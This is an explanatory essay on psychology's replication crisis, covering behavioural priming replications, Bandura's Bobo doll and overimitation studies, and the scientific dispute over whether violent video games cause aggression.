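By 2012 many psychologists had begun to doubt their field's methods. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn calculated that four choices, each of which can seem reasonable, together raise the risk of a false positive from 5 per cent to about 61 per cent. The choices are measuring two outcomes, adding participants if the first result falls short, adjusting for gender and leaving out one of three conditions. With similar methods, the three researchers produced a statistically significant result implying that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students almost a year and a half younger.

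Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist with a Nobel Prize in economics, had recently praised priming research in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. In September 2012 he wrote to researchers in the field that he saw "a train wreck looming" and urged them to repeat one another's experiments. In 2017 he acknowledged that he had put too much faith in small studies.

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, published the results of repeating 100 studies from leading psychology journals. The results were statistically significant in 97 per cent of the original studies and 36 per cent of the replications. On average, the effects in the replications were about half as large as in the originals. About a quarter of the social psychology findings replicated, compared with half of those in cognitive psychology.

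Larger projects have since found somewhat higher replication rates. In 2018 the Social Sciences Replication Project repeated 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, typically with much larger samples, and 13 succeeded. Many Labs 2, published the same year, repeated 28 findings in dozens of places each and confirmed 15. The crisis therefore did not show that most of psychology is false, but priming did unusually badly. In the first Many Labs project, in 2014, ten of 13 findings replicated, and the two clearest failures were both priming effects, one involving the American flag and the other money.

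### Professors and hooligans

In 1998 the Dutch psychologists Ap Dijksterhuis and Ad van Knippenberg reported that thinking about professors made people better at trivia. Participants who had thought about professors or intelligence answered 55.6 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 42.5 per cent for those who had thought about football hooligans or stupidity. The difference is equivalent to 2.6 questions out of 20.

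When sceptics asked for researchers willing to have their work repeated, Dijksterhuis volunteered. He and his colleagues first reran the experiment twice and found differences of only 2 to 3 points, which came entirely from men. He then helped Michael O'Donnell and Leif Nelson design the procedure for a 2018 *Registered Replication Report* on the study. Students spent five minutes imagining themselves as a typical professor or a typical hooligan and writing about it. They then answered 30 trivia questions, which were presented as part of someone else's project.

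Forty laboratories took part, and 23 of them recruited enough men and women to meet the criteria set in advance. Among the 4,493 participants in those 23 laboratories, the professor group scored 0.14 percentage points higher than the hooligan group (95 per cent interval −0.71 to 1.00). On a 30-question test, that is about a twenty-fifth of a question, and even the top of the interval is less than a third of a question. The original result would imply a difference of about four questions. Neither men nor women showed an effect. The difference was significant in only two of the 23 laboratories, and in both the hooligan group did better. Including all 40 laboratories changed the estimate to −0.02 percentage points.

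Defenders can point to an exploratory result in the same report. Nearly two-thirds of the participants said afterwards that the writing and the trivia might be connected, and this suspicion might have suppressed the effect. Among those who saw no link and did not think the writing had affected their score, the professor group scored 2.3 points higher, with an interval from 0.8 to 3.9.

But participants answered these questions after the writing and the trivia, so their group could have affected their answers. Leaving out the suspicious participants removed 71 per cent of the professor group and 61 per cent of the hooligan group. The people who remained were therefore no longer randomly divided between the groups, and the 2.3 points could come from differences between those people.

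Most attempts to replicate other priming findings have also failed. Mac Giolla and colleagues collected 70 close replications of 49 findings. Eighteen of the replications were by teams that included an author of the original study, and 12 of these found a significant effect in the original direction. None of the 52 replications by independent teams did, although about one would be expected to by chance alone. The original studies averaged 63 participants, and the replications averaged 434.

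### The case for priming

Meta-analyses, by contrast, have found that priming affects behaviour on average. Weingarten, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *From Primed Concepts to Action*, combined 352 effects from 133 studies in which people saw words connected with an action or goal. The average effect was about d = 0.35, and *On Priming Action*, their summary of the work, describes it as only minimally affected by publication bias. Dai and colleagues, who also included pictures and broader ideas such as money and God, found an average of 0.37 across 351 studies and concluded that priming is "a real psychological phenomenon".

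Defenders also argue that priming depends on people's goals. A word such as "achieve" might encourage effort only in someone who wants to achieve something. Dai and colleagues found some support for this. Words and images closely tied to a behaviour had an average effect of 0.38 in ordinary conditions, but the effect reversed when researchers had made the behaviour less attractive. However, only about one in ten of the studies varied how attractive the behaviour was, so the evidence for this is limited. It also gives little support to the walking experiment, because Dai and colleagues class old age as an idea that is not closely tied to a behaviour, and they found no such influence of goals for ideas of that kind.

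A broader defence is that priming depends on context, so a replication may fail because the participants, the place or the decade has changed. Researchers can test this if they name the condition that matters. In 1999 Margaret Shih and her colleagues reported that Asian American women did better at mathematics after questions about their ethnicity and worse after questions about their gender. *A Replication Attempt of Stereotype Susceptibility* (Gibson, Losee and Vitiello, 2014) found no significant effect among 158 women overall, but found one among the 127 who knew both stereotypes. *A Secondary Replication Attempt of Stereotype Susceptibility* (Moon and Roeder, 2014) followed the same plan and found no effect, even among women who knew the stereotypes.

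Context is also a poor explanation for the 52 independent failures. If priming worked in some settings and not in others, the results should vary more than chance predicts, with at least a few clear successes. Mac Giolla and colleagues found that chance accounted for nearly all the variation. More than 160 researchers worked on those replications, and they are unlikely to have all chosen the wrong conditions.

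### Why the averages disagree

| Evidence | Average d |
|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, all studies | 0.37 |
| The same, assuming severe bias towards significant results in either direction | 0.27 |
| The same, assuming severe bias towards significant results in the predicted direction | 0.03 |
| Preregistered results only (13 effects) | 0.02 |
| Mac Giolla and colleagues, replications with an original author (18) | 0.40 |
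| Mac Giolla and colleagues, independent replications (52) | 0.002 |

A meta-analysis averages the results that researchers chose to report. Suppose that priming had no effect and every study compared two groups of 30 people. Chance would still make some results significant in the predicted direction, with an average d of about 0.6. If these results made up 60 per cent of those published and the rest averaged about zero, the published average would be about 0.36, almost exactly what the meta-analyses found.

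Researchers would have to run about 2,400 studies to get 60 such results by chance alone, which is hard to believe. But flexible analysis could give each study a 30 per cent chance of success, and then 200 studies would be enough. The published average of 0.37 is therefore compatible with no effect, though this does not prove that it comes from bias.

Statistical corrections cannot settle the matter, because they depend on assumptions about which results went unpublished. Dai and colleagues emphasise that the effect survived most of their corrections, even some that assumed extreme bias. But it almost vanished when they assumed that journals strongly favoured significant results in the predicted direction. That kind of bias is plausible here, because a study in which words about old age made people walk faster would have been hard to publish as evidence for the theory.

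Dai and colleagues reasonably caution that the preregistered results are too few to be decisive and that journals may now prefer failed replications to successful ones. Still, the 95 per cent interval for those 13 effects runs from −0.20 to 0.24, which excludes the overall average of 0.37. A preference for failures also cannot explain the professor study's result, because the journal had committed to publishing the study whatever it found.

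The replications by original authors are harder to interpret. These researchers may know better how to produce the effect, or they may have had more freedom and more reason to find it. Eleven of their 12 successes were not preregistered, which makes the second explanation more likely.

For any priming effect, large preregistered replications should therefore count for more than a meta-analysis of small studies. The same holds in other areas of psychology. Amanda Kvarven and her colleagues compared 15 meta-analyses with multi-laboratory replications of the same effects and found that effect sizes were almost three times as large on average in the meta-analyses.

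The replications cover far fewer kinds of priming than the meta-analyses do, so they cannot rule out every effect. Nobody disputes that people can respond deliberately to a cue they notice, and such responses may account for some of the average effect of 0.37. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026), a blog post criticising Dai and colleagues, points out that 84 per cent of their effects came from words or images that participants could see, and that only 38 per cent came from studies that used a series of increasingly specific questions to check what participants had noticed. To establish the more surprising claim that ideas change behaviour without people noticing, defenders would need at least one procedure that reliably works in independent laboratories, and the post argues that the meta-analysis does not identify one.

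## The Bobo doll experiments and learning by imitation

Observational learning, or learning by watching others, can work even when people notice the influence, unlike behavioural priming. A child who learns to tie a knot from a parent watches openly and can often describe the steps afterwards. The psychologist Albert Bandura of Stanford University made observational learning central to his social learning theory. His best-known evidence came from experiments in the early 1960s with a Bobo doll, an inflatable toy that bounces back up when knocked over.

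Neal Miller and John Dollard argued in 1941 that people learn to imitate only if they copy an action and are rewarded for it. In their experiments, a model (the person being watched) chose one of two boxes, and observers found a reward if they went to the same box. Bandura (1971) objected in *Social Learning Theory* that a light marking the correct box would have worked just as well. The observers already knew how to walk to a box and learned only which one to choose. Bandura wanted to know whether people could learn a new action just by watching, before trying it or receiving any reward.

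### The 1961 experiment

Bandura, Ross and Ross (1961) tested 36 boys and 36 girls, aged three to five, from Stanford's nursery school. They put the children in groups of three with similar ratings for aggressiveness. Within each group, they randomly assigned one child to see an aggressive adult, one to see a quiet adult, and one to see no adult.

Children in the first two groups made pictures in one corner of a room while the adult played in the opposite corner. The quiet adult spent ten minutes assembling a construction toy. The aggressive adult turned to the Bobo doll after about a minute. This adult sat on the doll and punched its nose, hit its head with a mallet, threw it in the air and kicked it around the room, saying things like "Sock him in the nose". The researchers chose unusual acts because many children would punch an inflatable doll anyway.

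The experimenter then let every child play with attractive toys for about two minutes before saying she was keeping them for other children. She did this to annoy the children slightly, so that all three groups had some reason to be aggressive. Each child then spent 20 minutes in another room with a smaller Bobo doll, a mallet, dart guns, crayons and other toys, while observers watched through a one-way mirror.

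Of the 24 children who had seen the aggressive adult, 22 copied the unusual acts. About 70 per cent of the other children did not copy any. A third of the first group also repeated the adult's harmless remarks, such as "He sure is a tough fella", which nobody in the other groups did. The man who played the male model also scored the sessions, and he could usually tell which children had seen the attack. But a second observer scored half of the sessions and agreed closely with him, and bias could hardly explain such a large difference.

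It is less clear that the children became more aggressive in general. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they simply punched the doll or played aggressively with the guns. The researchers also counted how often children used the mallet aggressively on things other than the doll. Girls did so 18.0 times on average after seeing the aggressive adult, 13.1 times after seeing no adult, and 0.5 times after seeing the quiet adult. Most of the gap between the girls who saw the aggressive adult and those who saw the quiet one therefore seems to have come from the quiet adult calming the girls down.

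### Films and cartoons

In 1963 the same researchers reported an experiment with 96 children from the nursery school. Some watched an adult attack the doll in person, some watched a film of the attack, and others watched a film in which a cartoon cat attacked it. Afterwards, all three groups were more aggressive than children who had seen no attack, and the differences were similar in size.

The children copied the cat less closely than they copied a live adult. A course reading from Alison, an online learning company, calls the cat a "somewhat weaker teacher but an equally effective disinhibitor of aggression", meaning that it loosened the children's restraint just as much. An adult who hits a doll may teach a child a new way to hit it, but may also make hitting seem allowed, in which case the child may do things the adult never did. Imitation of unusual acts is good evidence of teaching,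 whereas a rise in ordinary aggression could come from loosened restraint alone.

### Learning and performing

Bandura's 1965 experiment separated what children learn from what they choose to do. He showed each of 66 children a film of an adult attacking the doll, with one of three endings. In the first, another adult praised the attacker and gave him sweets. In the second, that adult scolded and hit him. In the third, nothing happened to him. Each child then played in a room with the doll for ten minutes.

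Children who had seen the punishment copied less than the others, and the difference was largest among girls. Children who had seen the reward copied about as much as those who had seen no consequences.

The experimenters then offered every child juice and stickers for each of the adult's acts the child could reproduce. The three groups now performed equally well, according to *Albert Bandura*, a teaching page from the University of Texas at El Paso. Children in all three groups also reproduced more acts than they had during free play, so they must have learned the extra acts from the film without performing them earlier.

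Suppose a film shows someone performing ten acts and being punished for them. A child who watches it copies two of the acts in free play and eight when offered stickers, so the child had learned at least eight. A researcher who saw only the free play would greatly underestimate how much the child had learned, and might wrongly conclude that seeing the punishment had prevented learning. By the same reasoning, a film that ends with a burglar going to prison could still teach viewers how to break into a house, even if it made them less inclined to try. But even a child who can demonstrate an attack perfectly may never use it.

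Macmillan's *Imitating the Actions of Others*, an extract from a psychology textbook, compares Bandura's explanation with Edward Tolman's work on latent learning, which is learning that stays hidden until there is a reason to use it. Bandura thought rewards affect whether people perform an action but are not necessary for learning it. Researchers can measure learning in people without having them perform the action. To find out whether someone has learned a route by watching, for example, they can ask for the sequence of left and right turns.

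### Bandura's four processes

Bandura divided observational learning into four processes. The first is attention, because people cannot learn from what they do not notice. Television holds attention so well that, in one experiment he cites, children who watched a screen in a darkened room learned as much whether or not they expected a reward.

The second is retention. People store what they have seen as images or words, and words are often more efficient. Someone who memorises a route as "right, left, right, right, left" will probably remember it better than someone who tries to picture every corner. Mentally rehearsing an action also helps, even if the person cannot practise it.

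The third is reproduction, or turning the memory into movement. A young child may know from watching how to drive a car but be too short to reach the controls. Golfers have a different problem, since they cannot see their own swing and must rely on feel or on what others tell them.

The last process is motivation. People may hold back a behaviour they have learned if they expect punishment or disapproval, as the children in the 1965 experiment seem to have done. Motivation can also affect the earlier processes, because people watch more carefully and rehearse more if they expect a skill to be useful.

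Failure at any of these points can prevent imitation, and Bandura warned that even prominent models do not automatically produce similar behaviour. He thought the basic process was the same for live actions, pictures and words. People can learn to assemble a machine from a manual, for example, without seeing anybody do it.

### Which models people copy

Bandura expected people to pay most attention to models who are attractive or whose behaviour seems to work. Bouton and Lang's textbook chapter on his theory, *1960s*, adds that models typically have higher status or authority than the observer. Macmillan's *21.3 Learning by Observation* says that we learn most readily from people we see as similar to ourselves, successful or admirable.

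The experiments support some of this. In 1961, boys copied more of the male model's physical aggression than girls did, and both sexes seemed to copy him more than the female model. Some children thought the female model's behaviour was wrong for a woman, and one said, "That's not the way for a lady to behave." But these comparisons used groups of only six children, and the researchers acknowledged that the differences could be due to chance.

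Children also copy people they have little reason to admire. In an earlier experiment by Bandura and Aletha Huston, children imitated an adult's aggression equally whether the adult had been warm or cold towards them. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021) reports that children copied kind and unkind people equally at first, and preferred to copy the kind ones only once they knew that a task had more than one solution. The character of the person being copied may matter less when the observer doesn't know what else to do.

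Who people spend time with also limits what they can observe. Bandura contrasted members of delinquent gangs with Quakers, who have far fewer chances to learn aggressive behaviour. If a criminal label pushes young people towards friends who break the law, observational learning is one way those friends could influence them.

### Whether the children guessed what adults wanted

A common objection to the Bobo doll studies is that the children may have been trying to please the experimenters. Galanaki and Malafantis (2022), in *Albert Bandura's experiments on aggression modeling in children*, argue that children in an unfamiliar building with powerful adults may have wondered, "What do they want from me?" In the 1961 study, the experimenter even stayed in the room during the test, because some children would not have stayed there alone.

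All three groups had the same experimenter and the same annoying experience with the toys, so neither can explain why the groups differed. But only one group had seen an adult attack the doll, and those children could have taken it as a hint about how to behave. Galanaki and Malafantis accept that no research data support their broader psychoanalytic account, but this objection doesn't depend on that account.

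The objection applies much more to performing than to learning. In the second part of the 1965 experiment, the experimenters told the children exactly what they wanted them to do. But even children eager to please could reproduce only the unusual acts they remembered from the film.

### Copying useless steps

Later research gives stronger evidence that people copy others even when nobody seems to expect it. Overimitation is psychologists' term for copying steps that visibly do nothing to achieve the goal. *The direct perception hypothesis* mentions a three-year-old who twisted a useless pin 161 times after a demonstration.

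Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, tested overimitation on visitors to Edinburgh Zoo who did not know they were in an experiment. The researchers placed a transparent puzzle box among the zoo's interactive games. When a visitor came near, a researcher posing as another visitor slid away a bolt on top of the box and poked a stick into the hole underneath. This achieved nothing, because a false ceiling blocked the stick. She then opened a door at the front, used the stick to pull out a card, laughed at what was written on it, put everything back and moved on.

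Of the 100 people who saw this and then got the card out, 84 copied at least some of the useless steps. Only 18 of the 121 who opened the box without a demonstration did the same. The difference between the two groups corresponds to a d of about 2, roughly ten times the likely effect of a false expectation on pupils' IQ scores. Assignment to the groups was not strictly random, because visitors who reached the box too early joined the comparison group, but this is very unlikely to explain such a large gap. Adults copied about as much as children.

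None of the visitors said afterwards that they had suspected an experiment, so they probably weren't trying to please the researchers. They may have thought the extra steps somehow mattered, or were part of the proper way to use the exhibit.

Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues (2019) reviewed research on overimitation and concluded that it is flexible and normally useful. Someone learning to use an unfamiliar tool often cannot tell which steps matter, so copying all of them is a sensible start. Chimpanzees do this too when they cannot see how a box works, according to *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a 2023 review. Chimpanzees tend to drop a step when they can see that it is useless, while children keep copying it.

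Overimitation varies with the setting. In *Face-to-face learning enhances the social transmission of information* (2022), people performed 46 per cent of the unnecessary actions on their first attempt at a puzzle box and 38 per cent on their third. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014) found that the older children in a sample aged five to eight copied a live demonstrator more than one on video. Culture may also matter. *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills* describes studies in which San children in southern Africa overimitated as often as preschoolers in Brisbane. In another study, Aka forager children overimitated much less than the children of neighbouring Ngandu farmers, although most participants in both groups copied useless steps.

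In the most recent criticism of these studies, *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation*, Marin, Richert and Fong (2026) point out that most use puzzle boxes and unfamiliar adults. Many also score each action only as present or absent, so a child who taps a box once gets the same score as one who copies all three taps. Rewards and experimenters' replies to children's questions may influence the results too. These are good reasons to doubt detailed claims about why or exactly how children overimitate, but they do not seriously weaken the evidence for the basic finding that people learn new behaviour by watching others. That finding has much firmer support than behavioural priming or stereotype threat.

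### From a doll to a person

Copying an attack on a toy is very different from hurting a person. A Bobo doll is made to be hit, and a child who knocks it over may be playing without wanting to hurt anyone. One boy who had watched the male model said, "I want to sock like Al." The toy's novelty also seems to matter. In a repeat of the experiment reported in 1990, children who had never seen a Bobo doll were up to five times as likely to copy the aggression as children who had.

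In a film about the experiments, Macmillan's *Bandura's Bobo Doll*, the narrator replies that researchers have to use simulated targets, just as nobody would test bombardiers' training by asking them to bomb San Francisco. This is a good defence of the doll as a test of learning, but hitting practice targets shows only that a bombardier knows how to drop bombs, not that he would choose to bomb a city.

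Children's ideas about right and wrong can also weaken imitation. *Enactment of Third-Party Punishment by 4-Year-Olds* (2012) describes its experiment as partly a replication of Bandura's work. Children watched an adult present a story in which one doll mistreated another, and then retold it themselves. When the adult's version had the victim punished, some children copied this, but more changed the story and punished the wrongdoer. The demonstration only weakly influenced whom they punished.

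The Bobo doll studies also do not show how long any change in aggression lasts, because the children were tested within minutes. ShortCutsTV (2017), a publisher of teaching materials, explains that it would be unethical to try to make children aggressive in the long term, and that researchers can hardly control everything else that influences them as they grow up. Determining whether watching fictional aggression makes people violent would therefore require evidence about harm to real people, over a much longer period than the 20 minutes the children spent in a playroom.

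## Violent television, films and video games

The Bobo doll experiments showed that children can learn how to attack by watching an attack on film. Researchers have argued for more than half a century about a separate question, whether violent entertainment leads people to hurt others. Psychologists define aggression as action intended to harm somebody, from an insult to an assault, and most of the evidence concerns its milder forms.

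Craig Anderson of Iowa State University, Brad Bushman of Ohio State University and their colleagues hold that violent media are one of many causes of aggression. Christopher Ferguson of Stetson University, Andrew Przybylski of Oxford and others think the effect is negligible or an artifact of flawed methods. Most of the recent argument concerns video games, in which the player carries out the violence.

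According to Anderson and Bushman's General Aggression Model, a violent game affects the player in the short run by bringing aggressive thoughts to mind, stirring up anger and raising arousal (a faster heartbeat, for example), so that the player reacts more harshly to provocation. In the long run, repeated exposure is supposed to make aggressive thoughts a habit and dull the player's emotional response to violence (desensitisation). The claim about thoughts resembles behavioural priming and shares its weaknesses, but the claim about arousal does not depend on priming, because someone still worked up from a game may lose their temper more quickly.

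Sceptics answer that aggressive people may choose violent games, which would produce the same correlation. Boys also play more violent games than girls and get into more fights, so a study that doesn't control for sex will show a link even if the games don't make players more aggressive.

### Measuring aggression with blasts of noise

Researchers cannot let participants hit each other, so they use substitutes. Public Health Post's *Predicting Youth Aggression* mentions one in which participants decide how much hot sauce to put in another person's sandwich. The most common substitute is the competitive reaction time task, or noise-blast task. Participants believe they are racing an opponent to press a button, but there is usually no opponent, and the computer decides who wins. The loser of each round hears a burst of unpleasant noise. Before each round, participants choose the volume and length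 of the opponent's noise. In a version that Katja Borchert programmed for the software company Millisecond, volume runs from 0 to 10.

The task produces dozens of numbers for each person, and researchers must decide how to turn them into a score. Suppose Anna chooses loudness levels of 5, 5 and 5 over three rounds, and Beth chooses 2, 3 and 9. Anna scores as more aggressive if researchers use the first choice or the average, but Beth does if they use the highest choice. Researchers can also use duration, multiply it by loudness, or count only the rounds after a loss.

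Researchers have used nearly all of these scoring methods. In *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents’ aggressive behaviour*, Przybylski and Weinstein (2019) cite a count by the psychologist Malte Elson, who found that more than 125 papers had scored the task in more than 155 ways. In 2014, Elson and his colleagues applied different methods to the same experiments, and the size and statistical significance of the results varied widely.

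*The competitive reaction time task* (2019) defends this flexibility because it lets researchers test many hypotheses, and argues that laboratory tasks are valuable because they allow conclusions about cause. Both points are fair, but flexibility is useful only if researchers choose how to score the task before they see the results.

Even if researchers scored the task consistently, it would still be unclear what it measures. The opponent has agreed to take part, the noise does no lasting harm, and the experimenter has told the participant to choose a level. Someone who picks level 7 might be angry, competitive or curious.

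### What happened to the laboratory average

In 2010, Anderson and seven colleagues published the most influential meta-analysis in the field. In experiments on aggressive behaviour, the average effect of violent games was r = 0.21, or a d of about 0.43. They found little evidence of publication bias and reported that effects were larger in better experiments. The psychologist Rowell Huesmann titled his accompanying comment "Nailing the coffin shut on doubts that violent video games stimulate aggression".

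Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder (2017), in *Overstated Evidence for Short-Term Effects of Violent Games on Affect and Behavior*, reanalysed the same data and did find bias. Larger experiments had smaller effects, and suspiciously many results were only just statistically significant. Nearly all the null results were missing from the experiments that Anderson's group had rated as best. Hilgard and his colleagues estimated the true short-term effect on behaviour at no more than 0.15 and possibly as little as 0.02, depending on how they corrected for the bias.

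A smaller correlation takes many more participants to detect. If the true correlation is 0.21, about 140 participants are enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If it is 0.08, one of the corrected estimates, researchers need about 960. Four in five of the supposedly best experiments had fewer than 140.

In a reply written with Sven Kepes, Bushman and Anderson agreed that selective publication had harmed the field, but said that most corrections lowered the average only modestly. Some of those corrections are known to remove too little bias. Both sides now agree that the original average was too high, but disagree about how far to lower it. Hilgard's group did not challenge the correlations from surveys and long-term studies.

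An American Psychological Association task force concluded in 2015 that violent games are a risk factor for aggression. It found too few studies to say anything about crime, according to a passage quoted by Reason magazine. In *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association’s 2015 Task Force*, Ferguson and two colleagues had difficulty reproducing its meta-analysis because the task force had included some studies without relevant data and left out many available ones. Ferguson's team found a negligible average effect on aggressive behaviour. Effects on aggressive thoughts and feelings were small, and those on desensitisation were stronger, although the team thought weak methods had inflated the figures.

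Two retractions in 2017 also damaged confidence in the experiments. *Communication Research* withdrew a 2012 paper, co-written by Bushman, which had reported that playing a shooting game with a gun-shaped controller improved people's aim at a mannequin's head. Elson and Patrick Markey had noticed irregularities in the data, which nobody could check because the original records were unavailable. *Gifted Child Quarterly* withdrew another paper that Bushman co-wrote, on violent cartoons and children's performance in a verbal task, after questions about its data. Neither paper measured aggression, so removing them hardly changes the averages above.

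Experiments also can't easily separate the effects of violence from those of a game's other features. A shooting game may be more competitive than a puzzle game, or have more frustrating controls, and either could make players irritable. In *Null effects of game violence, game difficulty, and 2D:4D digit ratio*, Hilgard et al. (2019) dealt with this by modifying a single shooting game. They randomly assigned 275 male students to play a violent or less violent version, on either a hard or easy setting, then provoked them and gave them a chance to retaliate. Neither violence nor difficulty made a difference to how much they retaliated.

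Null results need checking too. In *How much evidence is p > .05*, Hilgard and his colleagues show that some studies reported as finding no effect provide strong evidence for that conclusion, some provide only weak evidence, and some even contain evidence of a difference.

Few experiments last longer than an afternoon. Gelman (2018), a statistician, mocked one by Bushman and others that had "long-term" in its title but had participants play daily for just three days. Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018), in *Does playing violent video games cause aggression*, had adults play the violent game *Grand Theft Auto V*, the peaceful game *The Sims 3* or nothing for two months. They found no significant changes in aggression or empathy straight afterwards or two months later. Fewer than 100 people took part, so this is better evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

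### The argument over small effects

To study the possible long-term effects of violent video games, researchers measure young people's violent game play and aggression, then measure their aggression again later and adjust for the earlier level. Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018) pooled 24 such studies in *Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression*. The studies followed more than 17,000 participants for between three months and four years. Playing violent games predicted later physical aggression with a standardised coefficient of 0.113, or about 0.08 after fuller adjustment for other influences.

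Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play*, pooled 28 samples with about 21,000 young people and found an average correlation of r = 0.059, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.034 to 0.084. They took this as evidence against a meaningful effect, although their interval includes the adjusted estimate of 0.078 from Prescott and her colleagues, who took their own result as evidence for one.

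The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a meaningful effect. Drummond and colleagues announced before starting that they would treat any correlation below 0.10 as too small to be meaningful. They admit that this threshold is debatable, since one reviewer of their paper wanted about 0.04 and another about 0.2. A correlation of 0.078 accounts for 0.6 per cent of the variation in aggression and one of 0.059 for 0.35 per cent, which makes both sound trivial.

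Jay Hull, one of Prescott's co-authors, prefers to describe the effect by comparing rates. Scientific American's *Do Violent Video Games Trigger Aggression* reports one of his earlier studies, in which 4.8 per cent of children who rarely played violent games were sent to the school principal for fighting during an eight-month period, compared with 9 per cent of frequent players. The frequent players' risk was nearly double, yet the effect size was only 0.083.

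The two descriptions are compatible. If the groups are equal in size and 6.9 per cent of all the children are sent to the principal, each correlation implies roughly these rates:

| Source of estimate | r | Sent to principal, rare players | Sent to principal, frequent players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull's earlier study | 0.083 | 4.8% | 9.0% |
| Prescott and colleagues, adjusted | 0.078 | 4.9% | 8.9% |
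| Drummond and colleagues, all samples | 0.059 | 5.4% | 8.4% |
| Drummond and colleagues, ten better-designed samples | 0.012 | 6.6% | 7.2% |

If violent games caused three more children in every 100 to be sent to the principal for fighting, many parents and teachers would care, so falling below a fixed cut-off of 0.10 is a poor reason to dismiss the effect.

A better reason is that something other than games could easily produce a correlation this small. Przybylski and Weinstein point out that some teenagers exaggerate for fun in questionnaires. If one teenager in 100 gives joke answers three standard deviations above average on two otherwise unrelated measures, the measures will correlate at about 0.08. Adjusting for earlier aggression would remove only part of this false link.

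Studies with better measurement seem to find smaller effects. Drummond and colleagues found an average effect size of 0.026 in studies that used a standardised measure of aggression and 0.113 in those that did not. The average was 0.028 where independent raters judged how violent the games were and 0.079 where they did not. In the ten samples that followed the most good practices, the average was 0.012, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

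Drummond and colleagues are not neutral judges of quality, and they chose this last comparison after seeing the data. The only two preregistered studies in their set were Ferguson's own, and both had null results. Clinical questionnaires are designed to identify seriously troubled children, so they may miss small increases in pushing and shoving. Still, more careful measurement would normally make a real effect of violent games easier to see.

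The two teams also disagree about whether effects build up over time. Drummond and colleagues found slightly smaller effects in longer studies. Prescott and colleagues found some sign of larger effects in longer studies, but only with a statistical model that assumes the true effect is the same in every study. That assumption is unlikely to hold here because the results varied so much.

### Differences between people and changes within them

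Imagine two boys who record their play and their fights for three months:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam, hours of violent games a day | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Sam, fights | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Max, hours of violent games a day | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Max, fights | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Max plays and fights more than Sam, which is a between-person association. But neither boy fights more in the months when he plays more, so there is no within-person association. A researcher who pooled both boys' data from all six months would find a strong correlation between play and fighting, and might wrongly conclude that Max would fight less if he played less. His fights could instead be caused by his temperament, family or friends.

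A common way to separate the two is the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. It estimates each person's usual level of play and aggression, then tests whether someone who played more than usual at one time was more aggressive than usual the next time. It also tests whether unusual aggression comes before unusual play. Because the model compares people with themselves, stable characteristics such as sex or upbringing cannot explain the result, though something that changes, such as a new group of friends, still could.

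However, if years of violent games had already made Max aggressive before the study began, the model would show his aggression only as a stable difference from Sam, not as an effect of the games.

### The dispute over Czech teenagers

*Does violence in video games impact aggression and empathy* (Lacko, Machackova and Smahel, 2024) used this model with 3,010 Czech adolescents, aged 11 to 16 at the start. The researchers surveyed them four times at six-month intervals, but only 1,052 remained by the last survey. Participants named up to three of their most-played games. The researchers scored each game's violence from 0 to 5, mostly using ratings from Common Sense Media, which reviews media for parents, and gave each participant the score of their most violent game.

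Adolescents who generally played more violent games were also generally more aggressive, with correlations of 0.24 for physical and 0.12 for verbal aggression. But a rise in the violence of an adolescent's games did not predict a later rise in their aggression. None of the six estimates was significant, and five were slightly negative. There was also no consistent sign that aggression led to violent games, since a rise in physical aggression preceded more violent play in one case and less in another.

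These results count against a large effect but are not precise enough to exclude a small one. For physical aggression at the last survey, the interval for the effect of games ran from −0.04 to 0.16, and by the standards Lacko and colleagues used, even 0.07 would be a medium effect. Their score also did not account for how long people played, so if a boy went from playing a game for one hour a day to playing it for five, his score would stay the same.

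Teng and Bushman (2026), in *Best Practice Procedures in Longitudinal Research of Violent Media Effects*, raised six objections, including the amount of missing data, doubtful measures and causal conclusions drawn from correlations. They thought it especially odd that adolescents with more empathy were also more aggressive. They reanalysed the data with simpler models and a measure that combined violence with playing time. Adolescents with more violent play were again more aggressive on average, but when an individual's violent play increased, their aggression later tended to fall. Violent play also came before a fall in the ability to understand other people's feelings, which would fit desensitisation.

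The original team replied in June 2026 with *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research* (Lacko, Machackova and Smahel, 2026). They accepted that some results depended on how they measured violent play, but found that no version consistently supported the General Aggression Model. The fall in empathy disappeared when they held effects constant over time. They also reported errors in Teng and Bushman's data. One participant had played games scored 2, 4 and 3, which average 3, but the reanalysis listed the average as 4. Across all participants, the reanalysis's averages correlated at only about 0.88 with the correct ones.

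Neither team found that people became more aggressive after playing more violent games than usual, which is the theory's most direct prediction. Teng and Bushman argue that the study observed its participants in mid-development, after much of the effect had already built up. This objection is reasonable, given the limitation described above. But the same stable differences would appear if aggressive children chose violent games, so the Czech data cannot show that earlier play caused those differences.

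Lacko and colleagues add that if effects had built up over the years, older participants should have shown a different pattern from younger ones, but neither analysis found this difference for desensitisation. They also object more broadly that a theory compatible with rises, falls and no change cannot be tested. Its defenders could respond by stating in advance how large an effect they expect, at what age and after how much play.

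Results elsewhere are mixed. In earlier work with Chinese adolescents, Teng and his colleagues found that increases in violent play went with increases in aggression, though the players rated how violent their own games were. Kersten and Greitemeyer questioned players over 27 sessions and found an effect of just 0.01 in one sample and no significant effect in another.

### A null result and its reanalysis

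*The Question of Violent Video Games and Aggression* (2025) disputes another prominent null result, from a 2019 registered report by Przybylski and Weinstein. They surveyed 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds about the games they played and asked a parent or carer about each teenager's behaviour, so that nobody reported on both the games and the behaviour. They used information from official age-rating bodies to determine how violent the games were.

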